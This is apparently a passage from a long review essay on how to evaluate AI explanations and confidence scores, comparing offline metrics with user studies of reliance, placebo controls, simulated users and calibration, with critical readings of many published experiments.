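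He and colleagues checked their judges more thoroughly than most researchers do. Experts found that 95.2% of the questions generated for Visual Fidelity were properly grounded in the explanation and the image, and 95.0% of the verifier's answers were correct. The sample had 210 questions from 100 explanations, about two per explanation. With two questions, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one mistake by the verifier changes it by 0.5. If mistakes are independent, about one explanation in ten will have its score changed this way.

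The check was less encouraging for Contrastiveness. He and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.46, and their agreement with the automatic score was 0.44 and 0.39. Much of the difficulty may lie in the concept itself, since the experts also disagreed about it.

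If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the overall result. Suppose a judge flags explanations that contain a false claim. It catches a share $s$ of the bad explanations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones. If it flags a share $q$ of all explanations, the true share of bad ones is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With $s=0.9$, $f=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, the true share of bad explanations is 14%, less than half of the 30% that the judge flagged. Fewer than half of the flagged explanations are bad, so showing each flag to users would cause many false alarms. To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to label a sample of the product's own explanations, including some that the judge did not flag.

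Industry teams may skip this step. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, including five research scientists at large technology companies. Those five reported that automated judges are almost always the default for open-ended text, because the scientists need results quickly and human labelling is rarely feasible. The academics were more willing to collect human labels, and one professor described labelling a small subset and comparing those labels with the automatic scores. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common either practice is, but other teams probably face similar time pressure.

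Hossain and colleagues then built ExCritique, a tool for inspecting the scores. It shows how Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness are distributed over a dataset and lets a user open any example to see the verifier's questions and answers. It also adds a score called Concept Attribution, the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

Some examples show how easily these scores can mislead. In one, the model was asked which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles. It wrongly answered that they were equal, and its explanation scored 1.00 on Contrastiveness because it supported that answer and no other. In another, the model described a black shirt as white, and its explanation scored 0.001 on Contrastiveness. A correct explanation that the shirt was black might have scored just as badly, because masking the colours had removed nearly all the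 evidence an explanation could offer, so the low score may not mean that the metric detected the error. In a third, the explanation got full marks for Concept Attribution by mentioning a cow and a sheep, although the question was about the relationship between them and the model got it wrong.

Sixteen people with experience in machine learning, most of them PhD students, spent ten minutes looking for bad explanations or questionable scores with ExCritique and ten minutes with a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. Nobody verified the flags, so some may have been mistaken. Still, several participants independently noticed that masking left too little evidence for Contrastiveness to work, a flaw that dataset-wide averages would not have revealed.

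## The case for testing with users

People who favour user tests argue that only users' decisions can show whether a signal works. A well-calibrated score of 70% achieves nothing if everyone who sees it would have accepted the output anyway, but an offline test would not reveal this. It would also miss any good that an unfaithful explanation did by prompting people to redo a calculation and find a mistake.

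### What a sound study needs

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged a review alone, then saw a model's verdict and could change their answer. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the verdict, according to LIME. The other half saw only the verdict. A study needs a group like this because the verdict alone changes people's answers.

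A placebo group, which sees a display that looks real but contains random scores or highlights, is just as useful and much rarer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, which included such a group. People who saw the model's verdict with a random heat map followed the verdict more often, and judged the reviews more accurately, than people who saw the verdict alone. People who saw a real heat map did better still. The model was much better than the participants at this task, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their results. Without the placebo group, Lai and Tan might have credited the whole improvement to the heat map's content.

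The share of wrong outputs should be realistic, but this is hard to arrange. If a product is wrong once in 20 times, a participant who sees 16 outputs may not see any errors, so researchers add some. In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, the model was 86% accurate, but half of the verdicts participants saw were wrong. A participant who followed every verdict would have scored 50% in the experiment and about 86% on an ordinary mix of reviews. Scepticism therefore helped participants more in the experiment than it would in real use. A team that adds errors should at least report results for right and wrong outputs separately, so it can recalculate the total for the real mix.

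Participants also need a reason to try. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base payment of €5.83. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that few studies of this kind discuss how payment may have affected their results. With a flat bonus for each correct judgement, participants lose the same amount whether they accept a wrong output or reject a right one. That would poorly reflect the stakes in a pharmacy, where a wrong dose can do far more harm than rechecking a correct one.

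Recording a participant's decision before and after the advice shows what the advice changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a participant already agreed with the model, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. Asking for an answer first could make people cling to it, but this may not be a serious problem. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested predictions of re-arrest with and without this step and found no clear difference in accuracy. Some users, such as a customer who knows no Spanish, can't produce a translation of their own to compare with the model's. A study can instead ask them whether they would send the model's translation, once before they see the signal and once after.

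The first decisions also show how accurate people are without AI. In the hotel study, they were right about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Final accuracy was 53.9% without highlights and 56.3% with them, which was not a significant difference. But the advice had lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in the group without highlights and raised it by 2.5 in the group with them, and the difference between these changes was significant. Detecting it required knowing each group's initial accuracy.

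Guo and colleagues recommend comparing the accuracy of people using the AI with that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the model alone was more accurate than people with any of the displays. Even a participant who always knew when to trust their own judgement over the model's would have been only slightly more accurate than one who always followed the model. An explanation could therefore have shown much benefit on that task only by making people follow the model more often.

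### Measures of reliance

Suppose participants see $R$ right outputs and $W$ wrong ones, and accept $A_R$ of the right ones and $A_W$ of the wrong ones. Four simple measures follow:

$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{A_R+(W-A_W)}{R+W}$$

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{A_W}{W},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{R-A_R}{R}$$

$$\text{wrong share of accepted outputs}=\frac{A_W}{A_R+A_W}$$

Over-reliance is the chance that people accept a wrong output. The last measure is the chance that an accepted output is wrong. The two can differ widely. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people accept everything it produces, over-reliance is 100%, but only 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

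*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on which measures to use. Sixteen reported decision accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Without a measure of under-reliance, a warning that frightened people into rejecting all of the AI's advice would look like a success, because over-reliance would be zero.

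None of these four measures uses the first decision. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure in two parts, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where the person keeps their right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

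If a doctor misses a fracture on 20 X-rays where the AI finds it, and corrects the diagnosis on eight of them after seeing the AI's, relative AI reliance is 0.4. If the AI wrongly reports a fracture on ten X-rays the doctor had correctly called normal, and the doctor keeps the original diagnosis on seven, relative self-reliance is 0.7. A doctor who always accepted the AI's corrections and never adopted its errors would score 1 on both measures.

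In the hotel study, highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. This conclusion is a little too confident, since the rise in AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and the true fall in self-reliance could be several points larger.

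Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person is right 50% of the time, and nothing on the screen shows which cases are which. The person should follow the AI every time, yet a fifth of those decisions would count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead define over-reliance as following the AI, in cases of disagreement, more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They then split the loss into two parts:

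$$S_{\text{ideal}}-S_{\text{actual}}=(S_{\text{ideal}}-S_{\text{same rate}})+(S_{\text{same rate}}-S_{\text{actual}})$$

$S_{\text{ideal}}$ is the ideal decision-maker's score and $S_{\text{actual}}$ is the participants' score. $S_{\text{same rate}}$ is the best score someone could get by following the AI exactly as often as the participants do, but choosing the best cases in which to follow it. The first bracket is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases.

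This split changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning that only made everyone more cautious would hardly have helped.

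A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people override wrong advice less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

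### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than finding out whether their trust is justified, but their answers are a poor guide to their decisions. In the hotel study, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, although people with highlights were more willing to switch to correct advice. A team that had measured only trust would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

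*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Like Google PAIR's questions about trust, even an accurate rating wouldn't show whether the advice was right.

Users also give more plausible explanations higher ratings for satisfaction and helpfulness, but an explanation of a wrong answer can be plausible. Ratings can still show that a display is confusing or that people will switch it off.

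### Five ways to present an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The study used DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

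The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The remaining two groups saw text that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One group's text argued that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | Decision accuracy | Rated helpful |
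|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

(The accuracy figures follow from the counts in the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in its main text.)

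One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. But they raised the acceptance of right answers much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. A team could truthfully report that these explanations increased over-reliance or that they made accepted answers more likely to be right.

It could not report either with much confidence. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the 3.8-point rise in over-reliance is

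$$\sqrt{\frac{0.542\times0.458}{96}+\frac{0.580\times0.420}{100}}\approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant contributed four of these judgements and a trusting person is likely to accept several wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which contradicts their claim that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. In a footnote, they acknowledge this result and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in every group had limited knowledge.

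All four kinds of explanation lowered false trust below the baseline. With the summary, the full trace, or the arguments for and against, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the trace's advantage on wrong answers was only 0.2 points. But the paper describes the arguments for and against as the only condition that achieved either result. The trace and the two-sided arguments gave practically the same decision accuracy.

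People who saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, and wrong answers made up the smallest share of those they accepted. They accepted 110 of 192 answers, the same number as people who saw no explanation, but 45 of those were wrong instead of 52. A team would hope for this pattern, because people chose better answers to trust without becoming more suspicious overall. However, the improvement was a difference of only seven judgements.

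A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between problems gave stronger results. In that model, two-sided arguments led to significantly better accuracy than no explanation (p = 0.032) and significantly fewer wrong acceptances than one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). The simple differences, 7.3 and 11.1 points, both have confidence intervals that include zero. The model's narrower intervals are odd, since allowing for such differences usually widens the interval around an odds ratio. The two results are also among 15 comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

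A placebo group would have been valuable here. For a correct answer to an integral, the argument against it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that appeared in the solution. If generic warnings like this made people read more carefully, showing the same warning under every answer might work as well, and it wouldn't have to be generated each time.

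The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. When half of the AI's answers were wrong, two-sided arguments led to better decisions than one-sided ones. If people's acceptance rates stayed the same, the order would reverse for any AI that was right more than about 64% of the time. For an AI that was right 90% of the time, decision accuracy would be 70.8% with one-sided arguments and 66.2% with two-sided ones, while accepting every answer would give 90%. Acceptance rates would probably rise with a more accurate AI, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a team can't assume that a result from a study with 50% errors will hold for its product.

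A team that relied on helpfulness ratings would have chosen one-sided arguments, the condition in which people accepted the most wrong answers. When asked whether these arguments had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, people responded positively 83% of the time. But DeepSeek V3 had written the arguments without seeing the reasoning of R1, the model that produced the answers. R1's actual reasoning trace was rated lowest.

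When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing traces make people worse at detecting errors. But participants gave the rating after their judgement, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

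### Choices that cost something

Using an answer involves more than judging whether it is right. People who doubt a translation can pay for a better one, and whether they should depends on the price. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) built that choice into a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*.

Forty-five people reviewed English machine translations of 16 short passages of spoken French. For each sentence, they could accept the machine translation or replace it with a professional one. A separate AI system then used the finished passage to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers chose passages for which this system answered correctly when it had a good translation. In 11 of the 16, errors in the machine translation led it to a wrong answer.

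To score well, a player had to find the sentences with errors that mattered. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, less a share for each sentence replaced, so replacing one sentence of four left nine points and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer lost the player six points. Someone who replaced every sentence would have got every question right but scored zero, while someone who replaced none would have got five questions right and finished with minus six.

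One group saw only the translations, another also saw a transcript of the French, and a third saw highlights on suspected errors:

| Shown with the translation | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights led to the highest accuracy but the lowest score, because people tended to replace any highlighted sentence. This fixed more errors but also wasted money on replacing sentences that were good enough. If the study had measured only accuracy, highlights would have looked like the best option.

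That conclusion depends on the points deducted for errors and checks, though. If a wrong answer had lost about 16 points instead of six, and people had behaved the same way, the group with highlights would have scored the same as the group with no help. A hospital might well penalize a mistranslation that heavily, but a tourist reading a menu would not. A team that uses this method should set the deductions to reflect the harm from errors and the burden of checking for its own users.

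The differences are uncertain because each group had only 15 people. Han and colleagues tested them for significance only among people with intermediate French, who numbered five to seven per group. The highlights were also better than a product could offer, because the software that made them had access to a correct English version of each passage. Participants seem to have received a flat $10, so they were spending points rather than money.

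Even so, the design can measure reliance on outputs that are only partly right. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all existing measures assume that an output is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. But a translated passage can be mostly right, and a small error may not matter for the user's purpose. Han and colleagues let people accept part of an output and judged the result by whether it served that purpose.

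### Cost, delay and artificial tasks

Critics usually object that user studies cost too much, take too long and test the wrong thing. Payments to participants are often a small part of the cost. Palod and colleagues paid each person at most $5 for about 20 minutes, so 125 people cost no more than $625. Getting experts to mark outputs as right or wrong costs more, but an offline test needs the same labels. The cost objection is stronger for products aimed at doctors or lawyers, who are expensive and hard to recruit.

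Delay is a problem because by the time a team has results for one model, it may be about to ship another that makes different mistakes. To reduce this problem, the team can repeat the offline tests for each new model and repeat the user study only when the offline results or the display change noticeably. It can also test more than one signal at once, as Palod and colleagues did, so that one round of recruitment informs several decisions.

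The objection about artificial tasks is the most serious. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used mainly laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Because researchers ask them to judge the outputs, participants know that some are wrong, so they are probably more alert than someone who has used a product for months without noticing an error. But they lose at most a few cents by being careless, which has the opposite effect, and nobody can say in general which effect is stronger.

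Supporters of user testing can reply that comparisons between groups may hold even if the absolute rates don't, because every group faces the same artificial conditions. This is reasonable for large differences but not always for small ones, as the effect of the error rate in the exam study shows. It is better to make the study more like real use. A company could show a signal to a random half of its own staff or customers, record whether they accept, edit or look up each output, and have experts check a sample of the outputs afterwards. This costs more than an online study, but the participants are actual users with real reasons to care about the outputs.

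### Simulated users

Testing with users can be slow and expensive, so a team might ask language models to stand in for them. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this idea in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* against an earlier study, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up. The opening words expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and the questions covered five subjects. On college mathematics, for example, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time when it sounded certain and 14.6% of the time when it sounded unsure.

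The simulated users behaved very differently from people and from one another. One small model looked up every answer, while another relied on the AI about 95% of the time in college mathematics when the wording was strong. In a second version of the test, with larger models, Mistral Small came closest to the human results, but its reliance rates were still off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculated that assuming no difference would be off by only 4.6 points, and that repeating the study with new people would be off by about 3.5.

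These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, well behind the best models of late 2026, which might do better. But a match between simulated and human results in one setting can't guarantee a match in the next, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Such false positives are a particular danger when testing signals, because the true effect of an explanation is often close to zero.

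Smaller comparisons suggest why models fail to imitate users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found signs of bias and a lack of depth when GPT-4o stood in for 30 people. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) warns that models tend to choose the menu label whose wording is closest to the task, which predicts the designer's intention better than the user's behaviour. A simulated user might likewise respond to "low confidence" as the designer hoped, even though many real users would not notice it.

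Simulated users are more useful for finding faults in a study before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds, so that researchers can read their reasoning and check whether they understood a question the same way. For example, a team might find that half of them read a confidence estimate of "85%" as the share of the answer that came from the source. The team could then fix the wording and test the new version on people.

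Simulations can also make a human study more precise if the team corrects them with human data. Suppose simulated users accept 60% of wrong answers over 2,000 trials. People complete 200 of the same trials, and on those the simulated rate is 12 points higher than the human rate. Subtracting the difference gives a corrected estimate of 48%. Hullman and colleagues explain that such methods can remove the simulation's bias under stated assumptions, for example that the people in the smaller sample represent the users the team cares about. The gain in precision depends on how closely the simulated decisions track the human ones from trial to trial. If they track them poorly, the team will need almost as many people as it would without the simulation.

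## Do good test scores predict better decisions?

A team could skip most user studies if offline tests reliably predicted their results. People who favour offline tests expect the predictions to be close to reliable. They expect users to make their best decisions with whichever of five signals ranks highest on calibration or discrimination, and to gain nothing from a signal with random values. People who favour user tests expect a much weaker connection. They think users' prior knowledge, their attention and the signal's appearance on the screen matter at least as much as its test score, so even a near-perfect signal might change few decisions.

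Direct evidence is scarce, because researchers have to measure several signals offline and then show them to people who are doing the same task.

### Scores for people who could not see the image

He and colleagues tested Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness offline, then showed the scores to people judging LLaVA's answers to questions about photos. Participants read the question, the answer and the explanation but could not see the photo. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or chose "unsure". Each condition had 30 people, who each judged ten answers, half of them correct. Participants gained 10 cents for each correct judgement and lost 10 cents for each incorrect one.

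On A-OKVQA, the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points. A placebo group saw random numbers under the same label:

| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 78.7% | 60.7% | 59.1% |
| Random score | 69.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Product of the two scores | 81.3% | 45.3% | 70.2% |

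(Accuracy leaves out "unsure" responses. The first column follows from the other published rates.)

Showing people random numbers cut over-reliance by 10 points, about two-thirds of the real score's effect. But it also made them more hesitant about right answers, so accuracy barely changed. With the real score, people accepted fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, which is good evidence that they used the information in it. On VizWiz, Visual Fidelity cut over-reliance by 10.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.3. Those questions had no placebo group, so some of the drop in over-reliance may have come from the same general hesitancy.

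He and colleagues then compared four scores under one label, to see whether better calibration went with better decisions. They report that calibration error explained about 60% of the variance in user accuracy. The table adds each score's discrimination from the offline test:

| Score shown | Calibration error | Discrimination (right minus wrong) | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.133 | 0.320 | 70.2% |
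| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 0.243 | 69.1% |
| Average | 0.227 | 0.212 | 66.2% |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.270 | 0.181 | 61.3% |

The 60% therefore rests on four data points. If calibration and user accuracy were unrelated, four points would still show a relationship this strong nearly a quarter of the time. Discrimination explains a little more of the variance, about 76%, and ranks the four scores in the same order as user accuracy. However, the discrimination figures come from the full set of 500 questions, while the calibration figures come from the 100 in the user study. Four points are too few to establish which property matters more.

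A fifth score, commonsense plausibility, could have helped to separate the effects of calibration and discrimination, but He and colleagues never showed it to users. It had the lowest calibration error on the study's questions, 0.075, even though it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Showing it should therefore have helped people most if calibration drives good decisions, and done almost nothing if discrimination does.

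Presentation also mattered. Accuracy was 68.6% when Visual Fidelity appeared as a list of details that the verifier had or had not confirmed, and 62.9% when it appeared as a number. An offline test of the score could not have predicted this difference. Accuracy was 64.1% when Contrastiveness appeared under its own name and 69.1% when it appeared under the generic label. He et al. conclude that labels made little difference. Chance could explain this 5-point gap, but it could then also explain much of the difference between the four scores.

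In a supplementary experiment, people judged each answer before and after seeing either the average of the two scores or both scores separately. Seeing the average mainly led undecided people to commit to a judgment. The share of "unsure" responses fell from 35% to 6%, while accuracy barely changed, from 63.9% to 63.5%. When people saw both scores separately, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 64.2%.

### Highlights for professional translators

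*QE4PE* gives more reason for doubt. In the main editing task, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Each saw one of three kinds of highlights or none. The first kind came from the quality estimator xCOMET-XXL, and the second marked words for which the translation model's uncertainty was high. The third marked whatever at least two of three other translators had changed when they corrected the same texts.

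The human-made highlights were better by an offline measure. They covered 55% of the text that Italian translators changed when working without highlights, compared with 37% and 35% for the two automatic kinds. For Dutch, the figures were 40%, 31% and 24%.

Most of this advantage disappeared in use. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and their individual speed mattered more than which kind they saw. Overall quality ratings were similar across the groups, though a detailed count of errors favoured the human-made highlights in Italian. Most translators did not find the highlights useful, even the human-made ones. Some said they were distracting because they often marked correct words.

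Highlights did help with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13, for example by negating a statement or inverting a number, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked every planted error, although they matched ordinary edits less well than the human-made highlights did. An offline measure that counts every word equally would not show this strength. But the test may have been too easy for that method, because the model had not made these errors itself. It probably assigned the altered words a low probability, which it might not do for its own mistakes.

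Only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They were also professionals who could compare every sentence with the original, and some said they did so because they didn't trust the highlights. The participants in the image study had no way to check anything. A better signal would probably improve decisions more when users can't get the same information themselves.

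### Simplified tasks and ratings

Even when two tests both involve users, the results of one may not carry over to the other. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two tasks based on photos of meals. In the simplified task, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what a simulated AI would decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested this kind of task as a cheaper way to test explanations. In the real task, 102 people decided for themselves whether the fat content was above a given percentage, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Some explanations showed four similar meals, while others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

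In the simplified task, people were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and most preferred the similar meals. In the real task, most preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people made the right decision 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. A team comparing performance on the simplified task would have had no reason to choose either explanation, while a team using ratings from the real task would have chosen the one that left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

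Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but someone deciding about a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They also had 11 other people do the real task while thinking aloud. Most preferred the similar meals, as in the simplified task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention.

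This evidence is about shortcuts in user studies, so it bears only indirectly on offline scores. The simplified task was also only partly misleading. Overall accuracy on the real task did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, but the simplified task did not reveal the difference between them in cases where the AI was wrong.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, compared offline scores with people's reactions. They tested ten systems from HotpotQA, a public contest in which systems answer questions from Wikipedia and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The contest scores systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those chosen by people. The researchers also made five artificial systems, including one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Seventy-five people each rated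 the output of one system.

Most correlations between the offline scores and people's ratings were below 0.5 on Kendall's tau, where 0.5 means that the score and the ratings rank about three in four pairs of systems in the same order. Scores for the answers matched people's ratings of correctness fairly well, but no score for the explanations clearly matched any one rating, such as whether the explanation helped people decide if the answer was correct.

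Among systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlation between the contest's main score and the ratings also fell over time, from moderate to low and sometimes negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The later systems may also have been closer in quality, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had aimed at the score.

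Fifteen systems of deliberately varied quality make a much better test than four scores. But each system had only five raters, so differences between individuals would have obscured any relationship. The researchers also collected mainly ratings. People in the meal study preferred the explanations that served them worse, so a weak match between offline scores and ratings does not show that the scores predict decisions poorly.

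### What a calibrated score can't do

Calibration may not be enough to improve decisions, even in principle. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the AI's instead. Half saw a confidence score, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". The score was well calibrated, and people chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their accuracy did not improve.

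The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was low, participants were right even less often than it was, so they gained nothing by relying on their own judgment. When its confidence was high, they had mostly already made the same prediction.

A little algebra shows how general this problem is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI reports confidence $c$, and a person is right with probability $h(c)$ on cases with that score. The person should follow the AI when $c$ is higher than $h(c)$, and otherwise trust their own judgement. Compared with always following the AI, the gain in accuracy is

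$$\text{gain}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;h(c)-c)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on half of its cases and 60% on the other half, and its scores are exactly these figures. Anyone who always follows it will be right 77.5% of the time. A person who is right on 80% of both halves can reach 87.5% by taking over the uncertain cases. A person who is right on 85% of the first half and 55% of the second can't gain anything. The score is equally well calibrated, and discriminates equally well, for both people.

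Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had only 36 people with the score and 36 without, so they could have missed a modest improvement. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 272 people. Without help, people were right 78.0% of the time, close to the AI's 80%. Accuracy was 79.0% for people who saw the AI's predictions and 79.6% for those who also knew its overall accuracy, and neither improvement was significant. It was 82.5% for people who saw a confidence score with each prediction and 81.5% for those who saw the AI's accuracy on similar individuals. Both results were significantly better than no help and slightly better than the AI alone. This fits the formula, because people who match the AI overall will probably beat it on some cases.

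The researchers chose cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a high score. People who saw the confidence score had about 2.8 times the odds of following a high-score error compared with people who saw only the prediction. For people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar individuals, the odds were 1.9 times as high. When the score was low, each signal cut the odds of following an error by about 40%. The two signals did not differ significantly on either kind of error.

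*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) bases recommendations for doctors on an experiment with 272 participants, evidently the same one that produced the 2025 figures. It reports that information about similar past cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But in the 2025 figures, this information made people more likely to follow such errors, though perhaps less so than a confidence score did. Overall, plain confidence scores worked at least as well as the information about past cases. The participants were also members of the public predicting incomes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how doctors would respond.

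### When worse calibration helps

People sometimes give a calibrated confidence score too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested people on four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Participants marked their answer and their certainty on a sliding scale, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then adjust their response. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. The advice was more accurate than the participants on every task, yet they changed their response only about half the time.

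The researchers trained a model to predict how people would react to advice, and used it to search for confidence levels that would lead to better final answers. With $A$ as the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, the new version was

$$p_{\text{shown}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

A $\beta$ above zero exaggerates confidence even when the advice is little better than a guess. If $\beta$ is 1, the displayed confidence is never below 73%. In new experiments with 50 people per task, some saw the original confidence and others saw the exaggerated version. Exaggeration raised accuracy on nearly every task, including by 8.5 points for British participants on the task of dating paintings. The formula keeps the scores in the same order, so discrimination stayed the same. Decisions improved even though calibration got worse.

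The exaggeration worked because it persuaded people to follow advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time. The gains were smaller on tasks where the advice had less of an advantage, and if users knew better than the AI, exaggeration would probably make their decisions worse. Participants never found out which answers were right, so they could not learn to discount the inflated figures. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can mislead users this way and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use.

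### Fitting the score to what the user knows

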